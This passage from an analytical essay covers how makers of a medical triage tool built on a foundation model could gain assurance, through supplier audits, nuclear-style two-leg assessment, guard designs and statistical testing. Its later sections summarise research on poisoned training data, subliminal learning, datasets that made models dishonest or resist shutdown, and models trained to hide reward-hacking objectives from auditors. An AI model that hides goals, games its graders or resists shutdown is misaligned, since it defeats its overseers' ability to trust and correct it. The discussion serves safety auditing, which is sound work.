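| Data sources and filtering | Lists of sources, filtering rules, samples of what the filters removed | A filter against sexual content also removed many pages about pregnancy | Add missed ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding; write test cases for it; send anyone who may be pregnant and has severe abdominal pain to hospital by a fixed rule |
| Test questions in the training data | The overlap with each medical test the supplier quotes | The data included 40% of one exam | Stop counting the exam score as evidence that the model recognises emergencies |
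| Post-training goals and graders | Instructions to raters, prompts for grading models, samples of graded answers | Raters marked down answers that sent people to hospital "unnecessarily" | List false reassurance as a likely cause of missed emergencies; raise borderline recommendations by one level of urgency |
| Evaluation and release decisions | Every test the supplier ran, including unpublished ones; who approved the release and who objected | The supplier never tested medical emergencies | Give no credit for the supplier's safety tests |
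| Protection of the weights | Who can copy or alter the weights, and what records they leave | One engineer could alter them without anyone else's approval | Add tampering as a cause; check more often for unexplained changes in output |
| Defect handling | Fault reports, how staff rank them, which remain open | The model loses early details in long conversations | Send the patient's key facts to the model again with every message |
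| Notice of changes | Which changes customers hear about, and how early | The supplier announces new versions but not new filters | Stop relying on notices as a safeguard; repeat the safety tests on a schedule |

A narrow question about what a filter removed could lead directly to new test cases, so it would be more useful to the device maker than a general question about whether the data represent its patients. IMDRF warns that general-purpose models typically aren't trained on data that represent a particular product's patients, so every supplier might give much the same answer to the general question, and that might not help the device maker choose one.

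A hazard analysis needs to cover why a model misses emergencies as well as how often. The instructions given to raters can help explain the misses, though they can't be used to calculate the rate. If a device maker knew that raters had discouraged the model from advising patients to go to hospital, it would write more test messages in which a patient plays down serious symptoms.

Information about the graders used in training could also affect the product tests. To meet the FDA's proposal for independent graders, the maker of the triage tool might use another company's model as the grader. But the supplier might have used the same grader in post-training. If so, the triage model has been trained extensively to produce answers that this grader scores highly, including some wrong ones. The maker would have to ask the supplier whether this had happened.

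A supplier's commercial interests are most likely to conflict with safety when it decides whether to release a model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. They recommend two kinds of audit for the near term. In the more thorough kind, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and interview staff. They could then tell if the company had published only its favourable results. An integrator would struggle to discover this by testing the model, because the missing results might concern tasks it never thought to try.

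Concern about weight theft is harder to justify for the triage tool, because its advice would stay the same if a thief copied the weights. Tampering could change the advice, and it might be hard to notice. IMDRF warns that people could mistake damage from maliciously altered training data for normal drift in performance. Even so, the device maker could do little about poor security at the supplier except watch for changes or choose another model.

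Notices of change need to cover more than new versions. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change how a model behaves without altering the model itself, by changing the hidden instructions it receives, the filters around it or how the service routes requests between models. If a supplier added a filter that blocked descriptions of heavy bleeding, it could still truthfully tell the maker of the triage tool that the model hadn't changed.

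### Auditing the supplier or relying on someone else's audit

An integrator could carry out these checks itself or rely on another organisation to do so. The usual objections apply much more strongly when integrators do their own audits. A large device maker with its own machine learning engineers might manage it, and could ask questions specific to its product. A small one probably couldn't interpret a training log even if the supplier provided it. A supplier with thousands of business customers could not reasonably let each of them audit it.

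Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the supplier so that everyone can rely on their conclusions. This would especially help organisations with little AI expertise, which would need to understand the auditors' report but not the records behind it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. If 1,000 integrators shared a cost of $1 million, each would pay $1,000. If each did its own audit at that price, the total would be $1 billion, spent mostly on reading the same documents.

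Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to refuse an audit. Financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts, and companies considering a merger let selected people examine sensitive records in isolated "clean rooms". Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, including having auditors work on the supplier's premises. Some answers, such as that 40% of an exam was in the training data, would do little to help a competitor copy the model. A list of unfixed faults is more sensitive because attackers could use it, so the supplier might show it only to auditors and to integrators whose products could kill someone.

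Relying on an audit makes sense only if the auditors looked closely enough. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely accept the company's statements about its training without checking them. At the next, they spend months, and see parts of the training data and information about past incidents. They get all the training data only at the third level. Auditors with partial access would have difficulty finding exam questions in the data. If a question appeared once, a random 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including it. The auditors would do better to have the supplier search the whole collection while they watched.

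Integrators would also have to trust the auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so their auditors could easily end up in the same position. The proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being audited.

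A shared audit might also leave the device maker's questions unanswered. In one sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditors have reproduced the company's tests of the model's abilities and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. The maker of the triage tool could then trust the supplier's published results more, but it still wouldn't know whether raters had discouraged the model from advising people to go to hospital. An integrator doing its own audit might have asked about that first. Makers of medical products could avoid this problem by agreeing on a list of questions and paying the auditors to answer them. They would need another arrangement for models with downloadable weights and for suppliers well behind the leading companies, because the proposal covers neither.

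## The case for requiring both, and limiting the model where one is missing

An integrator whose supplier refuses an audit can rely on its own tests, find another supplier, or let the model do less. People who favour the last option think a product that could kill someone needs evidence about how the supplier made the model as well as evidence from examining it. If either kind is weak, they think the integrator must get more of the other or make safety depend less on the model.

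The FDA's 2023 guidance comes close to this, but it lets the device maker define how much risk is acceptable. Britain's nuclear industry has used a stricter and more detailed version for about twenty years.

### Two legs for a bought-in instrument

Nuclear plants once measured temperature and pressure with analogue instruments. Manufacturers now mostly sell "smart" instruments, which contain a microprocessor and software and are designed mainly for larger industries. A plant operator that buys one is, like an integrator, responsible for safety but didn't write the software.

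*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes two "legs" that should support the case for any such system. "Production excellence" means that the manufacturer followed accepted standards, ran a quality system and tested every function. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks of the finished system by people independent of the manufacturer, preferably using different methods.

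ONR's two legs don't match process and product assurance exactly, because the first includes the manufacturer's own tests and the second includes an independent look at the manufacturer's working methods. ONR accepts that strengthening one leg may reduce what the other has to provide, but says "both legs need to be sound".

Guerra, Butler and George, in *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, describe a pilot assessment of a temperature transmitter, which reads a sensor and sends out a matching electrical signal. A full assessment goes roughly like this:

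1. The operator defines what the instrument must do and which of its functions the plant will use. The pilot left out a digital communication function that the manufacturer advises against using while the device is protecting a plant.
2. The manufacturer completes Emphasis, a questionnaire of more than 300 questions based on IEC 61508, and supplies evidence for its answers.
3. Assessors visit the manufacturer, question its engineers and record any gaps. The pilot visit took three days.
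4. The manufacturer or the operator carries out extra work to close the gaps.
5. An independent team examines the finished instrument. In the pilot, the team analysed the source code, proved mathematically that one fairly complex function met its specification, and tested how the device coped with a broken wire and a power cut.
6. The operator shows that the instrument suits its particular place in the plant.

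The pilot was meant to show that the method was feasible, so the team did only part of the work in step 5.

The independent team's findings also affect the first leg. If the team finds many faults, ONR expects the operator to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. Suppose the maker of the triage tool finds that its model misses ectopic pregnancies. Under the nuclear approach, it would fix that fault, perhaps by adding a rule for ectopic pregnancy. It would also ask the supplier what had gone wrong, and test other emergencies in pregnancy in case the same cause had affected them.

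### More effort for higher stakes

The work depends on the instrument's safety class, and class 1 is the most important. The table combines ONR's expectations with the failure rates that Guerra, Butler and George give for each class.

| Class | Highest acceptable chance of failure when needed | Typical independent checks | If the supplier refuses to share source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | Device tests, maintenance records, experience from earlier use | The operator may still be able to use the instrument if it does a wider range of other tests |
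| 2 | 1 in 100 | The same, plus analysis of the source code and independent certification | Once reasonable attempts to get the code have failed, statistical testing may be appropriate |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | The same, plus statistical testing and an independent safety assessment | ONR gives no example of a substitute |

The triage tool's target of at most 1 missed emergency in 200 would fall in the class 2 range, although nuclear classes also depend on what a system protects against. If the supplier refused access, statistical testing would be the nearest equivalent to ONR's answer.

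The number of tests is easy to work out. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 99% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, that chance must be 1% or less, which gives

n ≈ 4.6 / p

To demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 200, the triage tool would have to recognise about 920 emergencies without a miss. It would have to recognise about 46,000 to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000, the lowest that ONR thinks anyone can justify for a single computer-based system.

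A device maker could run 920 tests in an afternoon, but under ONR's conditions the result would count only if the tests reflected how often different situations arise in real use, each test started with the system in the same state, and the tested configuration was identical to the one in service. An integrator using a hosted model can start a new conversation for every test, but it can't guarantee that patients will get the same configuration next month. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which ONR warns can be difficult even for instruments.

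### What can make up for a gap

ONR requires compensating activities to address the specific weakness the assessors found. For example, an operator can't make up for a manufacturer's poor control of software versions by testing the instrument at a higher temperature. The table gives four examples, one from ONR and three from Guerra, Butler and George, each with its nearest equivalent for the triage model.

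| Gap in the supplier's process | Remedy for a nuclear instrument | Nearest equivalent for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| No formal staff development programme | Assessors review the engineers' CVs and qualifications | The same review, if the supplier agrees |
| No formal control of versions and changes | The manufacturer must put this right | The supplier puts it right, or the device maker runs its own frozen copy of a downloadable model |
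| No evidence that the tests cover every requirement | The manufacturer links each requirement to a test and justifies any it didn't test directly | The device maker does this for its own requirements; the supplier has no complete list for a general-purpose model |
| No design documents | The operator analyses the source code to work out what it does | None that gives a full account, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights in this way |

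The operator can't count the same work twice. If it uses a technique to fill a gap in the first leg, it can use that technique in the second only in a suitably different way, for instance with another tool. Suppose the triage supplier won't disclose which medical exam questions were in its training data, so the device maker writes 500 new cases to compensate. A separate team should write another set for the independent check.

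Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, a presentation for ONR, accepts that published findings from accredited test houses may support the case for a low-integrity component, but the operator must still check the evidence behind any certificate and whether it applies to the intended use. For more important components, the operator's assessors must see the manufacturer's confidential evidence, often under a non-disclosure agreement.

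### Twenty years of experience

R.T. Pearce, a Sellafield engineer, described the early years in a Nuclear Engineering International article written before mid-2013. The regulator raised the problem in 1999 and agreed the two-legged approach with the industry in 2006. An assessment cost £50,000 to £100,000 per instrument and could last a year. Most of that time went on persuading the supplier to take part; the assessment itself usually took five days. Few suppliers could show that they had followed IEC 61508, so assessors expected gaps.

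Suppliers worried about their intellectual property and the cost, and managers at the nuclear companies objected to spending so much to assess a cheap instrument. Pearce answered that they should compare the cost with that of the accident the instrument was meant to prevent. Suppliers became more willing to be assessed when they found that a successful assessment helped them sell more instruments.

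Obtaining source code was slow too. *Assessment and Qualification of Smart Sensors* (Guerra, Bishop and colleagues, 2010) reports that building the necessary relationships with manufacturers took many months and several meetings, although later requests were easier.

The full method is demanding even for a willing supplier. *Emphasis Class 1 and Class 2 Assessment of Rosemount Pressure and Temperature* (Saopraseuth, Wienhold and colleagues, 2019) describes how the manufacturer, Emerson, supplied more than 150 documents for each of two instruments and hosted assessors for seven days. Emerson's pressure transmitter became the first smart device in Britain to complete the Emphasis assessment at the level used for class 1, twenty years after the regulator raised the issue.

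For *Harmonized Component Level Safety Demonstration* (Guerra, Fletcher and Chozos, 2018), the consultancy Adelard interviewed ten people from British nuclear companies and the regulator. They said devices needing only the lowest level of assessment were the most common. Some companies used several channels for their most important systems, so that less depended on any one component. Companies also swapped assessments or sold them to each other, with the supplier's agreement.

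The UK's nuclear regulator examined how the operator of Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in south-west England, chose its independent checks (ONR, 2022). It judged the arrangements adequate but found two minor shortfalls in how the operator justified its choices. The industry has no agreed method for selecting these checks, so the choices are partly a matter of judgement.

These accounts show that the approach is workable, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. None compares how often assessed and unassessed instruments fail in service. Several also come from Adelard, which carries out assessments, and one was co-written by a manufacturer describing its own success.

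### Where the comparison with a foundation model is weak

Smart instruments are simple. A report on them from the International Atomic Energy Agency covers only devices with one well-defined main function that the user can't change, and excludes any device the user can program, however restricted the programming language. An integrator can give a foundation model almost any task by writing instructions in ordinary English, so a model would fall well outside the report's scope.

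The instruments also contain little software, typically tens of thousands of lines of code. Guerra, Bishop and colleagues found that the part that directly produces the measurement might be only a fifth of this, and that it mostly does simple calculations. Assessors can prove that part correct and then check that the rest doesn't interfere with it. A foundation model has no section for emergencies that an assessor could isolate and prove correct.

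Instruments also change slowly. The version of the pressure transmitter that Emerson put forward in 2019 had been released in 2012. Pearce wrote that every new version of an instrument's software needs a fresh justification, though a small change may need little work. If assessing a foundation model took a year, the supplier might replace the model before the assessors finished.

The first leg would be harder to apply even if the supplier cooperated. The questions in Emphasis come from a standard for engineering software and electronics, and many would make little sense for a training run. Assessors would have to agree on new questions and on which answers were good enough.

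Most of these differences make it harder to gather evidence about a foundation model. If anything, they make the rule for handling missing evidence more important.

### Giving the component less to do

Under ONR's guide, an operator without the evidence to justify a better figure should generally claim a chance of failure no lower than about 3 in 10 for a computer-based system each time the plant needs it. The operator can still use the system, but the rest of the plant has to provide nearly all the protection.

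Suppose the maker of the triage tool applied the same figure to its model. It would assume that the model misses 3 emergencies in 10, however well it did in published tests. To meet the target of 1 in 200, the other safeguards would have to catch all but 1 in 60 of the emergencies that the model missed, because

0.3 × 1/60 = 1/200

A few keyword filters would not achieve that. The device maker would have to get better evidence about the model or redesign the product so that something else made the dangerous decisions.

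Nuclear plant designers use a similar approach for their most important functions. Where such a function needs two different safety systems and one relies on a computer, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the other to work without a computer. The simpler system may lack useful features, but engineers can understand it fully, and a software fault won't disable it.

For a product containing a foundation model, this means putting a simpler component, called a guard, between the model and the patient. The guard either makes the dangerous decision itself or can veto the model's. It has to be simple enough for the device maker to check thoroughly, and the model must not be able to bypass it.

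### UpDoc's conversation and its fixed protocol

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, appears to work this way. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, meaning one that always gives the same dose for the same inputs.

FDA records confirm much of this. The clearance letter (FDA, 2025) is numbered K253281 and dated 23 December 2025. The agency's database entry (*510(k) Premarket Notification*) classifies the app as a drug dose calculator.

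FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains the design of UpDoc's software. A clinician sets each patient's type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood sugar targets and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice, by text or through a connected device. The software has a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", and it calculates instructions from the clinician's settings. UpDoc may make certain future changes without a new application, but those changes must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic".

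The summary never mentions artificial intelligence or a language model. That may explain why the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), dated 10 June, found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc announced its clearance on 25 June and described the app as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The clearance and the fixed dosing rules are on the public record, but the presence of a language model rests on the company's description. The law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* also describes the language model as handling the conversation and a fixed algorithm as handling the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* reaches a similar view, partly by inference from public documents.

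This design prevents a language model from inventing a dose, but if a patient says her blood sugar is 110 and the software records 210, the protocol may work as intended and still calculate the wrong dose. The clinician's maximum limits the harm. The app could also show the number on the screen and ask her to confirm it. The FDA's summary describes usability studies but gives no error rate for readings that patients speak or type in conversation, and it lists no clinical study.

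### The triage tool, redesigned

The maker of the triage tool could use a similar design:

1. The patient answers 12 yes-or-no questions by pressing buttons. Doctors choose the questions, which cover danger signs such as trouble breathing, a swollen throat and weakness on one side.
2. Ordinary code applies a table of rules, also written by doctors, to set a minimum level of urgency. Some answers lead straight to emergency advice.
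3. The patient describes the problem in their own words. The model asks follow-up questions and can raise the urgency, but the code ignores any attempt to lower it.
4. The tool advises someone to manage at home only if the button answers match a short list of minor problems, such as a cold in a healthy young adult, and the model hasn't raised the urgency.
5. Everyone else who doesn't need emergency advice goes to a nurse, who sees the patient's own words as well as the model's summary.

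Twelve yes-or-no questions and four age groups give 16,384 possible sets of answers, and a computer can check that the code follows the doctors' table for every one. If the supplier's service fails or changes without notice, the tool can drop the model, stop giving home-care advice, and send everyone without an emergency result to a nurse.

The clearest gain is that the model can no longer override a danger sign. If a patient presses "yes" for a swollen throat, the model's reply cannot downgrade the case to an appointment the next day.

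The overall gain is harder to calculate. Suppose that out of 1,000 emergencies, the model alone would miss 20 and the buttons alone would miss 100. If the two failed independently, both would miss the same emergency in 2 cases. But an emergency that doesn't fit the doctors' questions is probably unusual, so the model is also more likely to miss it. If 12 of the model's 20 misses were among the buttons' 100, the tool would miss 12 in 1,000 before the nurse became involved, which is six times the first estimate and above the target of 5.

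ONR tells its inspectors to be wary when an operator claims a large reduction in risk by combining several weak software systems, because it is difficult to tell whether they could fail together.

The short list and the nurse are therefore important. If 9 of the 12 patients don't match the list and go to a nurse, and the nurse recognises 8 of those emergencies, the tool and the nurse together miss 4 in 1,000. These figures are invented, and a real device maker would have to measure them.

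The redesigned tool is also much less useful. The original could answer every patient at three in the morning without any staff. The new one might send more than half of patients to a nurse, which costs money and creates a queue. Patients with a simple question would have to answer 12 other questions first, and cautious rules would send some people to hospital needlessly.

The device maker would face pressure to relax the limits. Adding to the list of minor problems would save nurses' time, and after an uneventful year the list might look too short. Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and argues that the confidence required should rise with the degree of automation and the consequences of failure. The maker could deal with this as UpDoc does, by deciding in advance which changes it may make and keeping the model out of the final decision in all of them.

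### When the guard has to understand the patient

UpDoc's protocol works with numbers, but patients describe their symptoms in free text. Critics can fairly object that a guard would have to understand the same text as the model. Keyword rules can't do that, and a guard that can is probably another language model with the same gaps in evidence.

The buttons avoid the problem by making the patient do the interpreting. A man who thinks his heart attack is indigestion may press "no" when the tool asks about chest pain. The code will handle his answer correctly, but he may still get the wrong advice. Testing all 16,384 combinations would not reveal this, because the mistake happens before the code receives the answers.

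A second model from another supplier might catch some of the first one's errors, but both may have been trained on many of the same web pages, so they may misinterpret the same phrase. Pearce describes a similar difficulty with instruments, where two that look different and come from different suppliers may contain the same components and software. The device maker would have to measure how often the two models fail together before relying on the second.

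The guard only has to recognise a few situations in which home care is safe, and send every other patient to a person. If it can't interpret what a patient writes, the result is extra work for a nurse.

Limiting the model in this way works only if the tool has somewhere safe to send people. Where there is no helpline and the nearest hospital is four hours away, sending everyone who doesn't match the list to hospital could cause harm too. The device maker would have to rely on the model's judgement, with whatever evidence it had, or decide not to offer the tool there.

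## Can testing outputs find the faults that matter?

A triage tool depends on the model's judgement when no nurse checks its decisions, and the tool's maker learns about that judgement mostly by sending the model messages and reading the replies. To show that the tool misses fewer than 1 emergency in 10,000, the maker would need to test it on about 30,000 emergencies without a single miss.

### Three divided by the number of tests

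As in the calculation for nuclear instruments, a tool that misses each emergency with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row. For 95% confidence, the maker looks for the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

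p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 4.6 in the nuclear calculation is the equivalent number for 99% confidence.

A single miss doesn't ruin the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive.

| Miss rate to rule out | Emergencies needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
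| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The maker has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 cases, sees one miss and only then decides to continue to 47,000, the second chance to pass lowers its real confidence to about 92%.

The tool also has to be much better than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. A tool with a true miss rate of 1 emergency in 30,000 would still fail the 30,000-case test nearly two times in three. A tool with a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass about three times in four.

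### What the 30,000 cases have to be like

The rule assumes that the test messages resemble the ones patients will send, in the same proportions. Real messages are the safest source. But if 1 message in 20 describes an emergency, the maker would have to sort 600,000 messages to find 30,000 emergencies. At a minute each, that is 10,000 hours of a doctor's time. Having a language model write the cases would be far cheaper, but the test would then show how the tool handles the kinds of message a language model writes.

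The cases must also be independent. Suppose the maker rewords each of 300 written cases 100 times, producing 30,000 messages. If the tool's mistakes depend on the illness and not on the wording, the tool will get all 100 versions of a case right or all 100 wrong. The upper bound would then be closer to 3/300, or 1 in 100. Failures seem to cluster like this. In the test of ChatGPT Health, 28 of the 33 errors came from one asthma scenario.

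The bound also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. If the marker overlooks a random tenth of the misses, the bound only rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000. But if the marker is a language model that makes the same mistake about an illness as the triage model, it could overlook every miss of that kind.

Computing time used to be the main obstacle to long test runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so doubts about the test set-up and the method of marking had become more important. This fits the triage tool, since sending 30,000 messages is easier than setting up the test and marking the replies correctly.

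Even a perfect test gives only an average over patients. Suppose the patient mentions a certain new weight-loss drug in 1 emergency in 50,000, and the model misjudges all of those emergencies. The maker's claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 could still be true.

### A new version restarts the count

The 30,000 results apply only to the version of the model that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the easier case of a programmer fixing one known fault. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so they thought the only way to become confident that a fix had added no new fault was to run the program for a long time without seeing one. A fix may change only a few lines of code, whereas a newly trained model may differ in every weight. After an update, the maker has no clean cases for the new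 version. Strictly speaking, the same is true after the maker rewrites its own instructions to the model.

The maker doesn't have to repeat all the work, though. It can send the same 30,000 messages to the new version, and the doctors' judgements about which ones are emergencies still stand. This works as long as nobody has used the cases to improve the tool. If the maker studies two misses and adjusts the tool's instructions until they disappear, the messages are no longer a fair sample, much as an exam is no longer a fair test of a model trained on its questions. A maker that did this after every update, with two updates a year, would need 60,000 fresh emergencies annually, more than many products will handle in real use.

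Recording the evidence for each claim would help. Shaw proposes storing each property of a system with its value, how credible that value is, and where it came from. For the triage tool, one entry might give a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, from 30,000 cases run on a named version with a named set of instructions. If the version or the instructions changed, the maker could see that the entry no longer applied.

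### The limits for critical software

Two papers from 1993 are usually cited for the view that testing can't establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

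Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used failure data from an experimental program to project how its reliability would improve with each repair. To reach the target, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Its mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, because the faults that caused the most failures tended to turn up first.

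According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing can still support a triage tool. Butler and Finelli were writing about systems such as flight controls, which may process ten inputs a second for hours. As an exception, they calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could check it against the same one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. They warned that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes longer than running the test. A patient may have one emergency in a decade, and a target of 1 miss in 10,000 emergencies is modest by aviation standards. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had credited them with fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.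 They had meant only that each claim needs a certain amount of evidence, and that readers should judge whether they can obtain it.

In their 1993 paper, they also argue that someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. By the same reasoning, if the triage tool had no misses in 30,000 tests and 30,000 people with emergencies then used it in its first year, the chance of at least one miss would be about even.

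To get better odds without more tests, the maker would need another reason to trust the model from the start. A good development process could supply one, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be weak. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 6 in 7, and even this assumes that the new project closely resembles the old ones. They concluded that adding such a record to a long test without failures improves confidence, but not dramatically.

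### Corrupted medical data and the standard exams

The calculation assumes that tests sample fairly from everything that could go wrong. Standard medical benchmarks do not, and they may miss harmful faults. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues studied medical language models whose training data contained false medical information. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, reports their finding that small amounts of misinformation could make harmful answers more common, while the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks.

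The researchers knew that harmful answers had become more common, so some test of the models' outputs did detect the damage, although the standard exams missed it. The study therefore doesn't prove that an integrator must inspect the training data, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A device maker that relied on a supplier's published exam scores would be badly exposed, but one that wrote its own tests for dangerous advice might not be.

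The review recommends testing for misinformation, checking answers against medical knowledge bases, monitoring invented content and adding safeguards around high-risk topics, none of which requires access to the supplier. It also argues that for products that look up documents or take actions, hostile instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. The supplier's training records would contain nothing about a web page written after training, but they could still show which medical subjects to test most carefully.

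### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Suppliers increasingly train models on text written by other models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a side effect they called subliminal learning, in work that *Nature* published in 2026. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce seemingly unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They then removed anything that hinted at the trait and trained a student model on the rest, but the student still picked up the trait.

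Subliminal learning has been reproduced outside the original laboratory, though unevenly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with small downloadable models. A student trained on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a strong preference for one politician named that politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but usually more weakly. One of the three models, Ministral 8B, was almost unaffected.

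They also trained a simple classifier to tell one biased teacher's number lists from an ordinary teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor reading the lists would presumably have done no better.

Product tests and process audits can each miss this fault. An integrator that tested the student only on number lists would see nothing wrong, but one that asked about politicians would see the problem immediately. An auditor who inspected samples of the training data would also miss it. A record of which model wrote the data could help. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) reports the same effect in ordinary prose. Training on a teacher's paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by about 18 points when the text contradicted it. The paper concludes that filtering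 the content appears insufficient, but that tracking the data's origins and testing the model that produced it may still work.

Of these experiments, subliminal learning most clearly supports keeping process records, because an integrator generally can't tell from a model's answers which other model wrote its training data. The records would have to cover the data's origin, not just its content.

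How much this matters for a commercial model is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from cases where the teacher and student started as the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in up to 50% of replies when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only about 13% when given none. Its rate before training was about 9%.

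Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, which seems right for the small models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service used. Either way, because the effect is sensitive to instructions, a maker that tests the model without the exact instructions its product will use could miss a fault that every patient would encounter.

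Someone with access to the training data and a model's weights might detect the hidden signal directly. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, calculated the direction in which the training data would push a model's weights and found that it correlated with the trait they had induced in the teacher. They think this shows promise for auditing data. A supplier or an auditor with that access could try the method, but the maker of the triage tool could not.

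### Ordinary training data with side effects

Training data can cause problems even when nobody has corrupted it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a commercial case reported by Anthropic. An unremarkable-looking dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills was found, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of the next version, Opus 4.8.

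Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like this, so Ye and colleagues generated 6,575 more automatically. Each was small and looked like ordinary training material, but made a model more likely to show one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, when guessing would have given 50%.

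The 63% is discouraging for anyone who hopes to judge a model by having an expert read samples of its training data. It probably understates what a good auditor could do with typical data, since Ye and colleagues were looking for datasets with surprising effects. But their datasets had only around 150 examples each, and a real auditor would face vastly more. The 86% is more encouraging, because it suggests that an AI system reading the full data could warn of some side effects before release. That would require the supplier to share the data itself, not just a summary in a model card.

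A device maker could have detected the dishonesty in Opus 4.7 by testing for it, but Ye and colleagues point out that there are too many possible side effects to check them all. The most useful process evidence in a case like this may be prompt notice of what the supplier has found. If the supplier disclosed that the model had become less honest, the maker of the triage tool would know to test whether the tool was giving patients false reassurance.

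### Searching for hidden behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The fourth had only ordinary access to the model, without its weights or training data. This suggests that ordinary access may not be enough to find such a fault, but one team might fail for many reasons, including bad luck.

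Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to admit to them. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behaved normally with everyone else, and another agreed with users even when they were wrong. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

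| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from an automated tool that holds long test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal calculations towards honesty | 22.3% |
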